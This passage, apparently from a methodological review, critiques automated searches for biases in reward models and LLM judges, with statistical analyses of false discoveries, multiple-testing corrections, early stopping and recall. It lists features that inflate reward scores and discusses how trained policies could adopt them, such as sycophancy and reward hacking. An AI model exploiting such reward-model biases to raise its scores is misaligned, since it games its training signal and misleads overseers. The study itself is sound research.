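Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, to look for patterns that distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones. In the subset that tests whether a response stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved structure rather than particular words, mainly the length and formatting of rejected responses. Markdown headers helped distinguish the two kinds of response in the factuality subset, and a teacher-like opening did so in the mathematics subset.

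The strongest pattern was apologetic refusal in the safety subset, with an odds ratio of 161 (1 would mean no association). Every response that matched it had the same label. But refusing is often the correct response to a dangerous request, so this pattern, like the word "awful" in a film review, may be part of what the label measures.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these results as recovering known reward model biases, although they tested no reward model. A strong association in the data isn't enough to show that a model uses a pattern, as UNMASK's own results on language inference illustrate. Of its ten final patterns, the one with the highest odds ratio, 10, was the only one that neither classifier was shown to use. The test of that pattern had only 27 pairs, so it could have missed an effect.

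Arcuschin and colleagues found that an applicant's fluency in Spanish and the formality of their writing affected models' decisions about them. They also found more familiar biases, such as gender bias.

### Retraining reward models

If a reward model favours a feature, developers can train it on comparisons in which the worse response has that feature. He and colleagues did this for three reward models, with a separate list of features for each. For each feature, they took 500 human-labelled comparisons and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o, in a second call, judged that the other response was still better and lacked the feature. Most pairs failed these checks or were too long, leaving 528 to 811 for each reward model.

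The researchers trained the reward model on an equal mix of these targeted pairs and ordinary comparisons. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary comparisons. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of misleading responses, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, and on JudgeBench as a measure of general ability.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
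|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
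| | JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

The control shows that ordinary comparisons account for 60 to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs contributed the rest, and most of the improvement on JudgeBiasBench for the two older models, but they added very little for the Skywork model. The reported percentages fit a RewardHackBench test set of 967 items, which would put the Skywork model four items ahead of its control.

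The improvements don't closely match the features. The targeted pairs did slightly worse than ordinary pairs in RewardHackBench's style category for two reward models and equally well for the third, even though several of the six features found in RM-Mistral-7B concern style. They did better than ordinary pairs on sycophancy for all three.

These results suggest that the targeted pairs are useful training data as a set. They don't confirm any individual feature, because He and colleagues trained on all of a model's features at once, and a useless feature could go unnoticed among useful ones. Leaving out one feature at a time would measure what each contributes. Another test would be to repeat the procedure with standard biases, or with features that had failed the two-directional test. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from training on difficult comparisons in general,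 not from the search. The reward models may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's editing, since the edited response was the worse one in every targeted pair.

Quantified uncertainty shows why it matters to confirm that a feature is a bias before correcting for it. The correction trains a reward model to prefer answers that don't state how uncertain they are. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already tend to undervalue correct answers that admit uncertainty, so the correction could make this worse. GPT-4o checked that the response without stated uncertainty was better overall, but not whether the uncertainty stated in the other one was justified.

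### Retraining judges

Lai and colleagues similarly had the teacher add biases from their library to the rejected responses in UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons. They then trained two judges on the edited comparisons with DPO, and trained copies on the original comparisons as a control. The table shows error rates on RewardBench.

| Judge | Category | Before | Original comparisons | Edited comparisons |
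|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Overall | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| | Reasoning | 10.9% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| | Safety | 13.6% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Overall | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| | Reasoning | 22.2% | 21.8% | 18.1% |
| | Safety | 13.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

Training on the edited comparisons lowered the two judges' overall error rates by only 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. The improvement looks much larger against the control, because training on the original comparisons made both judges worse. The gain came from reasoning questions, which make up nearly half of RewardBench. Both judges made more mistakes on safety questions than before training, and a developer might not accept that tradeoff.

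RewardBench is also where BiasScope found these biases. The judges did not train on its comparisons, but the library describes mistakes they made on those comparisons, so an improvement on RewardBench may not carry over to other data. As with RewardExplainer, the experiment did not compare the full list with a shorter one. Training on length bias alone might have achieved much of the same improvement, because many of the labels describe fuller answers.

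### A harder test for judges

Lai and colleagues also used BiasScope to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench. They chose ten biases they had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and made ten versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 answer pairs, with a bias added to the wrong answer. From these 6,200 pairs, they kept the 1,341 that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged whichever answer came first. Human annotators then removed 163 pairs whose answers turned out to agree, which left 1,178.

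The researchers tested five much larger judges, released in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on JudgeBench to 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro, and Kimi K2's rose from 27.4% to 56.0%. The most robust judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, went from 11.9% to 20.4%. The average rise was 25.9 percentage points. Lai and colleagues conclude that a search on a small, cheap model can uncover biases that also affect large proprietary ones.

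This would be an important saving if it held generally, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. JudgeBench-Pro contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the added biases had no effect and Qwen3-32B misjudged 20% of the original pairs in both orders, all ten versions of those 124 pairs would pass the filter. That would give 1,240 pairs, close to the actual 1,341, and other judges would do badly on them because the questions were hard.

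The same five judges' error rate on the unedited versions of the selected pairs is missing. Subtracting it from their error rate on JudgeBench-Pro would measure the effect of the edits. The edits probably had some effect, since adding biases also raised the average error rates of all seven smaller judges on the full, unfiltered JudgeBench. The size of the effect in large judges is unknown, and a single score for ten biases can't show which of them transferred.

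### Which features a trained policy would adopt

A policy trained on a reward model's scores won't necessarily adopt every feature the reward model favours. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy may never learn favoured features that it almost never writes.

The frequencies in the first table roughly indicate which features are more likely to spread. Explanations in brackets appeared in 5.5% of ordinary responses about the model's consciousness and raised the reward by an average of 1.7. If the penalty coefficient β were 1 (an invented value), the formula for the optimal policy would multiply the odds of such a response by about 5.6, raising the frequency to roughly 25%. Triple spaces raised the reward by a comparable amount, about 1.2. But if the starting policy wrote them once in a million responses, the same formula would predict about three in a million.

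By this reasoning, the less surprising discoveries deserve more attention than the most surprising ones, which may be among the least urgent. Advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory already appeared in 16.5% of responses to prompts about such theories, and claims to learn continuously appeared in 10.2% of responses to prompts about the model's nature. These figures come from Wang and colleagues' mixture of six open models, and another policy would start with different frequencies. Frequencies also change during training, so a rare feature can become more common for unrelated reasons and then start to be rewarded. Wang and colleagues therefore think even unlikely biases are worth knowing about. Training a small policy against Skywork-V2-8B and counting the 17 features before and after would show which ones became more common.

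## False discoveries when many candidates are tested

A feature with no effect on the reward can still pass a test by chance, and a search that tests hundreds of features will usually produce several of these false discoveries. Wang and colleagues test 320 candidates on each topic. If none of them affected the reward, about 16 would still pass at the usual 5% level. Over 20 topics, that would add up to about 320 false discoveries.

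The problem remains when some candidates really do raise the reward. Suppose 20 of the 320 do, and the test detects 80% of them. The search then finds 16 real features and wrongly accepts 15 others (5% of the remaining 300), so nearly half of its list is wrong. A reader couldn't reliably tell them apart, because a real bias such as triple spaces sounds no more plausible than many flukes.

### Two ways to limit the errors

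A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the feature had no effect. To account for many tests, researchers usually control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery in the set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass, with the share counted as zero if none pass. For a search that typically confirms 40 features, a false discovery rate of 5% allows about two false ones. A family-wise error rate of 5% means that 95% of such searches produce no false discoveries.

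The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold, which is its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value in the ranking that meets its threshold, and accepts that feature and every feature above it. Here are both methods applied to ten invented p-values:

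| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
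| 8 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Six features would pass without correction, five pass with Benjamini-Hochberg, and two pass with Bonferroni. The third feature misses its own threshold, but it passes with Benjamini-Hochberg because the fifth feature meets its own.

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are related. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee needs the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, which is often a fair assumption when candidates overlap. Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense if people will check every feature on the list, since a few false ones will then do little harm. The stricter Bonferroni correction makes more sense if a developer will retrain a reward model against each feature, because a false one could do harm.

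### Why the highest scores are too high

A search ranks candidates by their measured effects and keeps the best. The largest measured effect is usually an overestimate, because a candidate is more likely to rank first if its random error was positive.

This error can be estimated for the first round of Wang and colleagues' search, which tests 64 candidates on 16 prompts each. If every feature's reward difference varies as much as that of triple spaces, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, an average over 16 prompts with one response each has a standard error of 0.6. If the errors were independent, the best of 64 candidates with no effect would typically appear to raise the reward by about 2.3 standard errors, or 1.4. Every candidate is added to the same responses, so the errors are not independent, which lowers the expected figure to around 1. By comparison, the confirmed effect of triple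 spaces was about 1.2.

Later rounds can correct these errors if they use new prompts. Wang and colleagues draw a new batch for each round from the same training pool, so some prompts can come up again. Suppose "ends with a proverb" scored well because three prompts happened to suit a proverb. If those prompts return in the next round, they raise the feature's score again, so a second high score is not independent evidence. The language model that writes variations also receives the earlier scores, so it may propose "ends with a proverb about patience", which fits those three prompts even better.

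The number of tests is hard to define in an evolutionary search. A Bonferroni correction for 320 candidates assumes that the researchers chose all 320 before looking at the data, but the search generates most of them based on earlier results on the same pool.

Held-out data solves this. The search ends with 10 finalists per topic, chosen without using the held-out prompts. Only those 10 are tested on the new prompts, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10, or 0.005, instead of the 0.00016 needed to correct for all 320 candidates. The new measurements also have no built-in tendency to be too high. But if the researchers change the search after seeing the held-out results, they can't reuse the same prompts for a second held-out test, because those prompts have now influenced which candidates are chosen.

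### The two-of-three rule

Wang and colleagues had two sets of held-out prompts and used the first as a validation set. They used all three rewriters to add each finalist to responses on this set, then pooled the results. Each finalist had to pass two one-sided t-tests, one for an average reward difference above zero and one for a judge win rate below 0.5. They multiplied each p-value by the number of finalists for the topic and required the result to be below 0.05. After a final check by hand, 17 finalists remained.

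The second set, the test set, was for a final check on those 17. This time the researchers tested each rewriter separately and required an effect with at least two of the three. They sorted the three p-values and doubled the middle one:

$$p = 2\,p_{(2)}$$

The doubling allows for an effect that is real with only one rewriter. That rewriter's p-value may be tiny, and the middle p-value will then be small if either of the other two is small by luck. The probability that at least one of those two falls below the threshold by luck is at most twice that threshold. This holds even if the rewriters' errors aren't independent, which is useful because all three edit the same responses.

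One candidate from the Python topic was a "Notes:" section in each function's documentation, listing assumptions and edge cases. It raised the reward by 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26 with the three rewriters. The middle p-value was about 0.002. Doubling it and multiplying by the number of candidates, 17, gives 0.074, well above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had chosen for this stage. With only one rewriter and no correction, the feature would have looked like a clear discovery.

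Of the 17 candidates, 13 passed the reward test, 12 passed the judge test, and ten passed both. The seven that failed were not all false discoveries. "Hope this helps!" does raise the reward, but the judge's verdicts favor neither including it nor leaving it out, so it probably passed the validation stage by luck. The sentence about what would change the model's view also raised the reward with every rewriter. It failed because the judge's verdicts went against it in two rewriters' versions, clearly in only one, and favored it in the third's. Since the verdict depends on which rewriter made the edit, testing more prompts might not settle the question.

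Two of the ten successes are weaker because they passed the two tests with different pairs of rewriters. Advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory raised the reward when GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku made the edits, but the judge disfavored it only in edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok. The description of mistakes that get people caught shows the same pattern. For both features, only GPT-5 mini's edits met both parts of the definition of a bias, and the search had used GPT-5 mini to select the candidates. If features had to pass both tests with the same two rewriters, eight would remain.

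### What correction within each topic leaves open

At the validation stage, Wang and colleagues corrected for multiple testing among the finalists within each topic separately. This limits the chance of a false discovery to 5% per topic. In the worst case, the chance of at least one false discovery across the 20 topics is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the expected number of topics with a false discovery is one. Correcting for all 200 finalists together would have required a significance threshold of 0.00025 instead of 0.005.

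The worst case is more likely than it may seem, because the search favours features that worsen the judge's assessment, and these need to pass only the reward test by chance. A feature that affects neither the reward nor the judge's assessment would have to pass both tests by chance, which is very unlikely.

The pooled test may also be less strict than its threshold implies. It combines three edits of each response, and the reward differences from any two rewriters have a correlation of about 0.5. If the test treats the three as independent observations, it understates the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. A reported p-value of 0.005 should then be about 0.03.

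The analysis on the test set mostly avoids these problems, because the two-of-three rule avoids pooling and the final correction covers all the topics at once. With 17 candidates and a threshold of 0.01, the chance of any false discovery is at most 1%. The paper describes this correction inconsistently. According to the text, it applies within each topic, but according to a table caption, the researchers multiplied every p-value by 17. The printed values fit the caption. If the researchers had corrected within each topic, 15 candidates would have passed the reward test instead of 13, but the same ten would have passed both tests.

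These calculations all treat each prompt as separate evidence, but the language model wrote several prompts for each scenario, so some are closely related. Yang and Shi (2026) show in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* how much such repetition can matter. They studied a procedure in which a language model drafts 30 hypotheses about machine learning benchmarks and then keeps 10. They singled out this procedure after seeing the results of 19 evaluations, so they confirmed it in new runs with criteria fixed in advance.

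The procedure raised the score, the number of true hypotheses beyond what a panel of other models predicted, by 1.77 per run. The 90% interval was 1.30 to 2.25 when it accounted only for variation between runs, but it widened to between 0.38 and 3.30 when it also accounted for the same hypotheses recurring in different runs. A bias search could make the same check by resampling whole scenarios instead of single prompts. The result for triple spaces would probably hold, but some of the smaller effects might not.

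### Stopping early without extra errors

Arcuschin and colleagues study decisions with two outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a loan, and use McNemar's test. It ignores applications that get the same decision with and without the feature and compares the rest. If b applications succeed only with the feature and c succeed only without it, the test statistic is approximately

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

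Suppose 1,000 applications include 60 that succeed only with the feature and 40 that succeed only without it. The effect is 2 percentage points, z is 2, and the p-value is 0.046. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, so this feature fails, although a split of 68 to 32 would pass.

The correction changed the results when the researchers applied their pipeline to 281 candidates for Gemma-2-9B. Being female raised loan approvals by 2.2 percentage points (p = 0.003), and being African-American by 1.8 points (p = 0.002). Either result would be convincing on its own. But among 281 features with no effect, about 14 would have p-values below 0.05, and the corrected threshold was 0.00018. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore report no demographic bias for this model. They also report one significant financial feature, a lower loan-to-income ratio, but its printed p-value of 0.001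 doesn't meet the stated threshold either. They may have corrected for fewer candidates, since their method counts only those that survive an earlier filter.

Most of their budget goes on collecting the target model's decisions, so they test in stages, starting with 200 applications and adding more each time. Repeated testing creates its own false discoveries. If researchers test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stop at the first success, a feature with no effect passes about 14% of the time. The O'Brien-Fleming method, which comes from clinical trials, prevents this by making early success very difficult. If α′ is the corrected threshold and t is the fraction of the data used so far, the threshold at that stage is

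$$\alpha_t = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a two-sided test at level α′ would require. With 50 candidates, α′ is 0.001. Halfway through the data, a feature needs a p-value of about 0.000003 to stop early. At the end it needs 0.001, almost as if nobody had looked before.

Once a feature has changed at least 25 decisions, the pipeline also uses a simulation to estimate the feature's chance of eventually passing, and drops it if that chance is below 1%. This rule can't add false discoveries, though it can miss a real bias. Together, the two rules cut the number of pairs tested by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000.

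Early stopping tends to exaggerate effects, because a feature stops early when its measured effect is unusually large. The evidence that the effects exist is stronger than the evidence for their size. The researchers ran the pipeline on seven models and three tasks, with the family-wise error rate set at 5% in each of the 21 runs. They found 52 biases, while chance should produce false discoveries in about one run at most.

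Of their 52 confidence intervals, 17 include zero, which seems to conflict with the results of McNemar's test. The method for calculating the intervals probably explains this, because it treats the decisions with and without the feature as two independent samples. McNemar's test accounts for each pair of decisions coming from the same application, so it can detect effects that those intervals are too wide to show.

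Ravuru and Srivastava take the other approach and control the false discovery rate. They split their labelled data in two and use the first half to test whether each rule is associated with each label, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The inference task has 172 rules and three labels, which makes 516 tests. Associations that pass must be significant again on the second half, which removes most of the false ones. For example, if 40 associations pass the first stage and two are false, each false one has at most a 5% chance of passing again at the 5% level, so the expected number of false associations left is at most 0.1.

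They also require a minimum odds ratio in both halves. With thousands of examples, a rule can have a tiny p-value even if the association is too weak to matter, and correcting for multiple tests does not remove such rules. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Arcuschin and colleagues set a minimum effect size.

### BiasScope accepts any increase

Lai and colleagues use no significance test. A candidate bias passes if it raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench's 620 pairs by any amount.

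Suppose a feature has no effect, but editing the answers changes the judge's verdict on 60 pairs. If each change is equally likely to create a mistake or correct one, the error rate stays the same about 10% of the time and rises about 45% of the time. The feature passes whenever the error rate rises, so about nine of 20 such candidates would enter the library.

The true figure could be much higher. A judge with an error rate of 37% is right on 63% of pairs. If the edits changed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 63% of the changes would create mistakes, and a feature with no effect would pass about 97% of the time. But close calls are probably the easiest to change, and those may be evenly divided between right and wrong, so the true figure should lie between the earlier estimate and 97%.

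Some of the 14 biases reported for Qwen3-8B depend on the lenient rule. If edits change 10 to 20% of verdicts, the error rate must rise by 2 to 3 percentage points to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Twelve biases pass, but moral licensing and stereotype bias fail, with about two and five extra mistakes respectively. A Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates would raise the required increase to roughly 4 to 5.5 points, and between eight and eleven biases would still pass.

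Lai and colleagues measured the effects they report on the same 620 pairs they used to decide which biases to accept. This makes the averages too high, because they leave out candidates that lowered the error rate. If each edit changed 60 verdicts, even a list of features with no effect would show an average increase of about 1 point. The reported averages for the seven judges are between 4.5 and 10.8 points, so chance selection explains only a small part of them. They could remove this problem by choosing biases on half of JudgeBench and measuring their effects on the other half.

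The lenient rule also makes it hard to interpret how many biases BiasScope finds. Lai and colleagues replaced the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with two other models. For the judge LLaMA-3.1-8B, the original teacher found 29 biases, GPT-OSS-120B found 19 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B found 9. Lai and colleagues argue that if teachers were introducing spurious biases, the weaker one should have found more. But when about half of all ineffective candidates pass, a teacher can find more biases by proposing more candidates.

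The rejected candidates would help show how many of the accepted ones are flukes. At least in the simpler case above, a feature with no effect is about as likely to lower the error rate as to raise it. So if three candidates lowered it, about three of the accepted ones are probably flukes. If 20 lowered it, most of a list of 29 accepted candidates would be in doubt.

### How many pairs a small effect needs

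Strict thresholds reduce false discoveries but miss more real biases, unless the researchers also collect more data. For a one-sided test, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the true reward difference, σ is its standard deviation across pairs, z_α depends on the threshold, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The confidence intervals that Wang and colleagues report imply standard deviations from about 0.8, for "Hope this helps!", to about 7, for the checklist for reporting bad behaviour. The table shows the pairs needed to detect a reward difference of 0.3.

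| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Pairs if σ = 2.4 | Pairs if σ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 400 | 3,400 |
| 10 (finalists in one topic) | 0.005 | 750 | 6,400 |
| 320 (all candidates in one topic) | 0.00016 | 1,270 | 10,800 |
| 6,400 (all candidates in 20 topics) | 0.000008 | 1,700 | 14,500 |

Testing 320 candidates instead of one, with the correction for multiple tests, only triples the number of pairs needed for each candidate. The spread of the reward differences and the size of the effect matter more, since halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs.

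With about 250 pairs and a correction for 10 finalists, the smallest difference a search can reliably detect is about 0.5 if σ is 2.4 and about 1.5 if σ is 7. The final list is therefore biased towards features with large or very consistent effects. Developers may also care about small effects, because a policy can learn a common feature even if its bonus is small.

Arcuschin and colleagues similarly calculated that their own test, with 1,600 applications, a threshold of 0.001 and decisions that change in 20% of pairs, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 percentage points. The average effect they report is 3.4 points. Some models changed their decisions in fewer than 20% of pairs, which makes smaller effects detectable. Even so, the pipeline probably misses many biases of about 3.4 points, and chance has likely inflated the measured size of those it detects.

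A follow-up experiment supports this. The researchers tested nine features from the hiring task on Gemma 3 12B, using every application and three new sets of edits. They had previously confirmed four of these features as biases in at least one model, but not the other five. The four confirmed features raised the acceptance rate by an average of 1.6 points, and the other five raised it by 2.0. All 27 measurements were positive. This shows that a feature that fails a strict test may have as large an effect as one that passes, although the experiment is not a direct replication because the original results came partly from other models.

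### What a tiny p-value cannot show

A test on counterfactual pairs can show that the edited responses score higher on average, but not whether the feature or something else in the edit is responsible. Suppose a feature has no effect, but the rewriter's unintended improvements add an average of 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 2.4. With 250 pairs, the p-value would typically be about 0.02. With 2,500 pairs, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so more data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

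In Wang and colleagues' search, long bullets had an average gain 15 standard errors above zero when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but they lost most of their effect with other rewriters. Testing on held-out prompts can't reveal this dependence on the rewriter, because a rewriter's edits follow the same patterns on new prompts as on old ones.

Testing on fresh data also failed to reveal a measurement fault in the study by Yang and Shi. Their early results suggested that showing Claude models the results of cheap experiments improved the models' hypotheses, and the finding held up in several tests planned in advance. They later discovered that their score was biased, and the finding no longer held once they corrected it.

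A better test would compare the feature's effect on the reward with that of a neutral edit instead of with zero. For each response, the rewriter would make one version with the feature and another with a change of similar size that should not matter. This would control for any general benefit of rewriting, but not for other changes that come only with the feature, such as an answer contained in an added quotation.

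### Adding up evidence as the search goes on

The methods above require knowing in advance how many tests, or how much data, there will be. This is hard to know in a search that keeps adding candidates and retesting the survivors. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) presents POPPER, a system for testing hypotheses that language models generate. One language model agent designs an experiment that could provide evidence against the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect), and another runs it and reports a p-value. POPPER then combines the results and decides whether to run another experiment.

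To combine them, it converts each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. Reinvesting the winnings in each new experiment multiplies the e-values together, and if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore check the total after every experiment and stop whenever they like. The conversion is

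$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

In one example, POPPER tests whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of an immune protein. The printed numbers fit κ = 0.5:

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | None (no result) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The final product exceeds 20, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis at the 5% level. Judging by the printed total, POPPER counted the third experiment, which produced no result, against the hypothesis as if its p-value had been 1.

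The same method could let a bias search accumulate evidence for each candidate across batches of prompts. Suppose a feature has a p-value of 0.03 on each new batch. Each batch then contributes an e-value of 2.9, and the product of these e-values passes 20 after three batches. The method is less sensitive in a single test, where a p-value would have to be about 0.0006 to give an e-value of 20.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on two conditions that a bias search could easily break. First, the data for each test must not have influenced the choice of what to test, so every round would need new prompts, and the running product of results would have to start again from 1 for each new variation. Second, if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment must also be true. An edit that improves the response in some unrelated way violates this condition, because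 the reward rises even though the feature has no effect, and multiplying such results together would build up false confidence that it does.

The guarantee also covers only one hypothesis at a time. If 320 ineffective candidates each had their own running total, up to 16 on average could still reach 20. A Bonferroni correction raises the target to 6,400, and the feature in the example would then need nine batches instead of three. But this again assumes the search will stop at 320 candidates.

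Online false discovery control does not need that assumption, because it treats candidates as a stream with no fixed end. It gives the search a limited allowance for error. Each test uses some of the allowance and each discovery restores some, so a search that keeps finding biases can continue, while one that finds nothing has to meet stricter and stricter thresholds. None of the five bias searches uses this approach. It would suit evolutionary search well, provided that each test used new prompts. New prompts should add little to the cost, since a language model already writes the prompts and most of the cost comes from judging the responses.

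## What the proposer does not think of

Wang and colleagues' search ended with no candidates for questions about common health problems, even though triple spaces raised the reward on those questions by about 1.1. The search missed this bias, presumably because the proposer never suggested anything like triple spaces for that topic.

A search tests only the features that its proposer suggests or that later variations add. An empty result therefore means that none of those features passed, not that the reward model is clean. Arcuschin and colleagues describe this limit as inherent to any automated way of generating candidates. For a bias A, the chance of finding it is a product:

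$$P(A \text{ found}) = P(A \text{ proposed}) \times P(A \text{ confirmed} \mid A \text{ proposed})$$

More test data and better statistics improve only the share of proposed biases that the tests confirm. If a proposer suggests half of a reward model's biases and the tests confirm 80% of those, recall is 40%. Unlimited test data would raise recall only to 50%.

### Why a feature never becomes a candidate

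Sometimes no sampled response has the feature. If it appears in one response in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The proposer also needs something to compare it with. If a feature has frequency f and the proposer reads k responses to a prompt, the chance that the group includes responses both with and without the feature is 1 − fᵏ − (1 − f)ᵏ. For groups of four, this gives:

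| Share of responses with the feature | Chance that a group of four includes both kinds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

A feature is as hard to spot when nearly every response has it as when almost none does. If a reward model favours the usual chatbot tone and all the sampled models write in that tone, the rankings won't show the preference.

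A proposer can also miss a feature that is present in the responses it is given. A response of a few hundred words has countless properties, including the order of its points and the number of commas. Wang and colleagues' proposer returns a fixed number of features per prompt, so it can list conspicuous features and leave out subtle ones.

The proposer may also suggest biases that appear in its training data, whatever the responses contain. Arcuschin and colleagues encouraged this by asking the proposer what might influence a "malicious or biased human" and giving protected attributes as an example. Of the 52 biases they report, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and the other six concern fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and formal writing. The demographic biases are worth knowing about, but they make up most of the list partly because of what the researchers asked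 for.

### Planting biases in a reward model

To estimate what their proposer misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They chose three features that a program can detect by matching character patterns: an affirmative opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. One ordinary reward model served as both the target model and the reference judge. When a response had the planted feature, the program added a bonus to the target's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. It also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that might affect them. The researchers ran ten trials at each setting and checked whether the proposer named the planted feature.

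One experiment varied how common the feature was by pairing the three features with different topics. The proposer succeeded most often when substantial shares of the responses had and lacked the feature, and less often as the feature became very rare or very common, as expected from the table above. However, ten trials give only a rough success rate. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and ten out of ten are compatible with a rate of 72%.

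In the other experiment, they planted only the affirmative opening, kept the bonus fixed and varied the noise. The proposer still named relevant features when the noise was many times larger than the bonus. The proposer can't have learned much from the rankings at that noise level, so this result is weak evidence of sensitivity. Suppose the bonus is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and four of eight responses begin with "Sure". Even if only the bonus and the noise affected the scores, those four would have the higher average only about 56% of the time.

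Wang and colleagues conclude that the proposer does not strictly look for features that separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. It may have suggested affirmative openings because they are a well-known chatbot habit, or because it lists whatever noticeably differs between responses. Either way, it would have named the feature without detecting the bias. Headings and lists are just as well known, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the proposer would name a feature that nobody has written about.

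Shuffling the rewards would help test whether the proposer uses them. If it named affirmative openings just as often after shuffling, its success would not depend on the rewards. Wang and colleagues always kept some bonus, so they do not have this comparison.

Yang and Shi ran this kind of control in their study of hypotheses about machine learning benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small experiments, read the results and proposed ten claims. On one benchmark, 50% of its claims were true when it saw the real results, compared with about 19% when it saw shuffled results. When it saw no results, about 69% were true, but these were more often claims that other models already expected. GPT-6 Astra was therefore using the evidence, which led it to less obvious claims. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not benefit in the same way. On the same benchmark, 79% of its claims were true without experiments and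 45% with them. A bias search would need to run the control on its own proposer, because models differ in how well they use evidence.

### Did the search miss anything obvious?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they probably did not find every bias, since only seven of the 20 topics produced final candidates. But based on the recall experiment, they think the search is unlikely to have missed any obvious and pervasive ones.

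Their own results make this hard to accept. Triple spaces clearly raised the reward on 11 of the 20 topics, yet they appear among the final candidates for only one, politics. At least five of the other ten of those topics ended with no candidates. The researchers removed similar candidates by hand at the end, which might have hidden a few repeat discoveries but can't explain the topics that had no candidates left. For this bias, recall was roughly one topic in 11, and the single success depended on a typo in a sampled response.

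If triple spaces don't count as an obvious bias because ordinary responses don't contain them, the claim becomes considerably narrower. The recall experiment supports the view that the proposer will usually mention a familiar feature that a moderate share of responses have. A prepared list would also cover most such features, so the evidence for recall is strongest for the features where an automatic search is least needed.

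The word "pervasive" is also a problem under either reading. If it means that a preference affects many topics, triple spaces are a counterexample. If it means that nearly every response has the feature, then in the experiment, recall fell in exactly those cases.

### Planting biases in a loan officer

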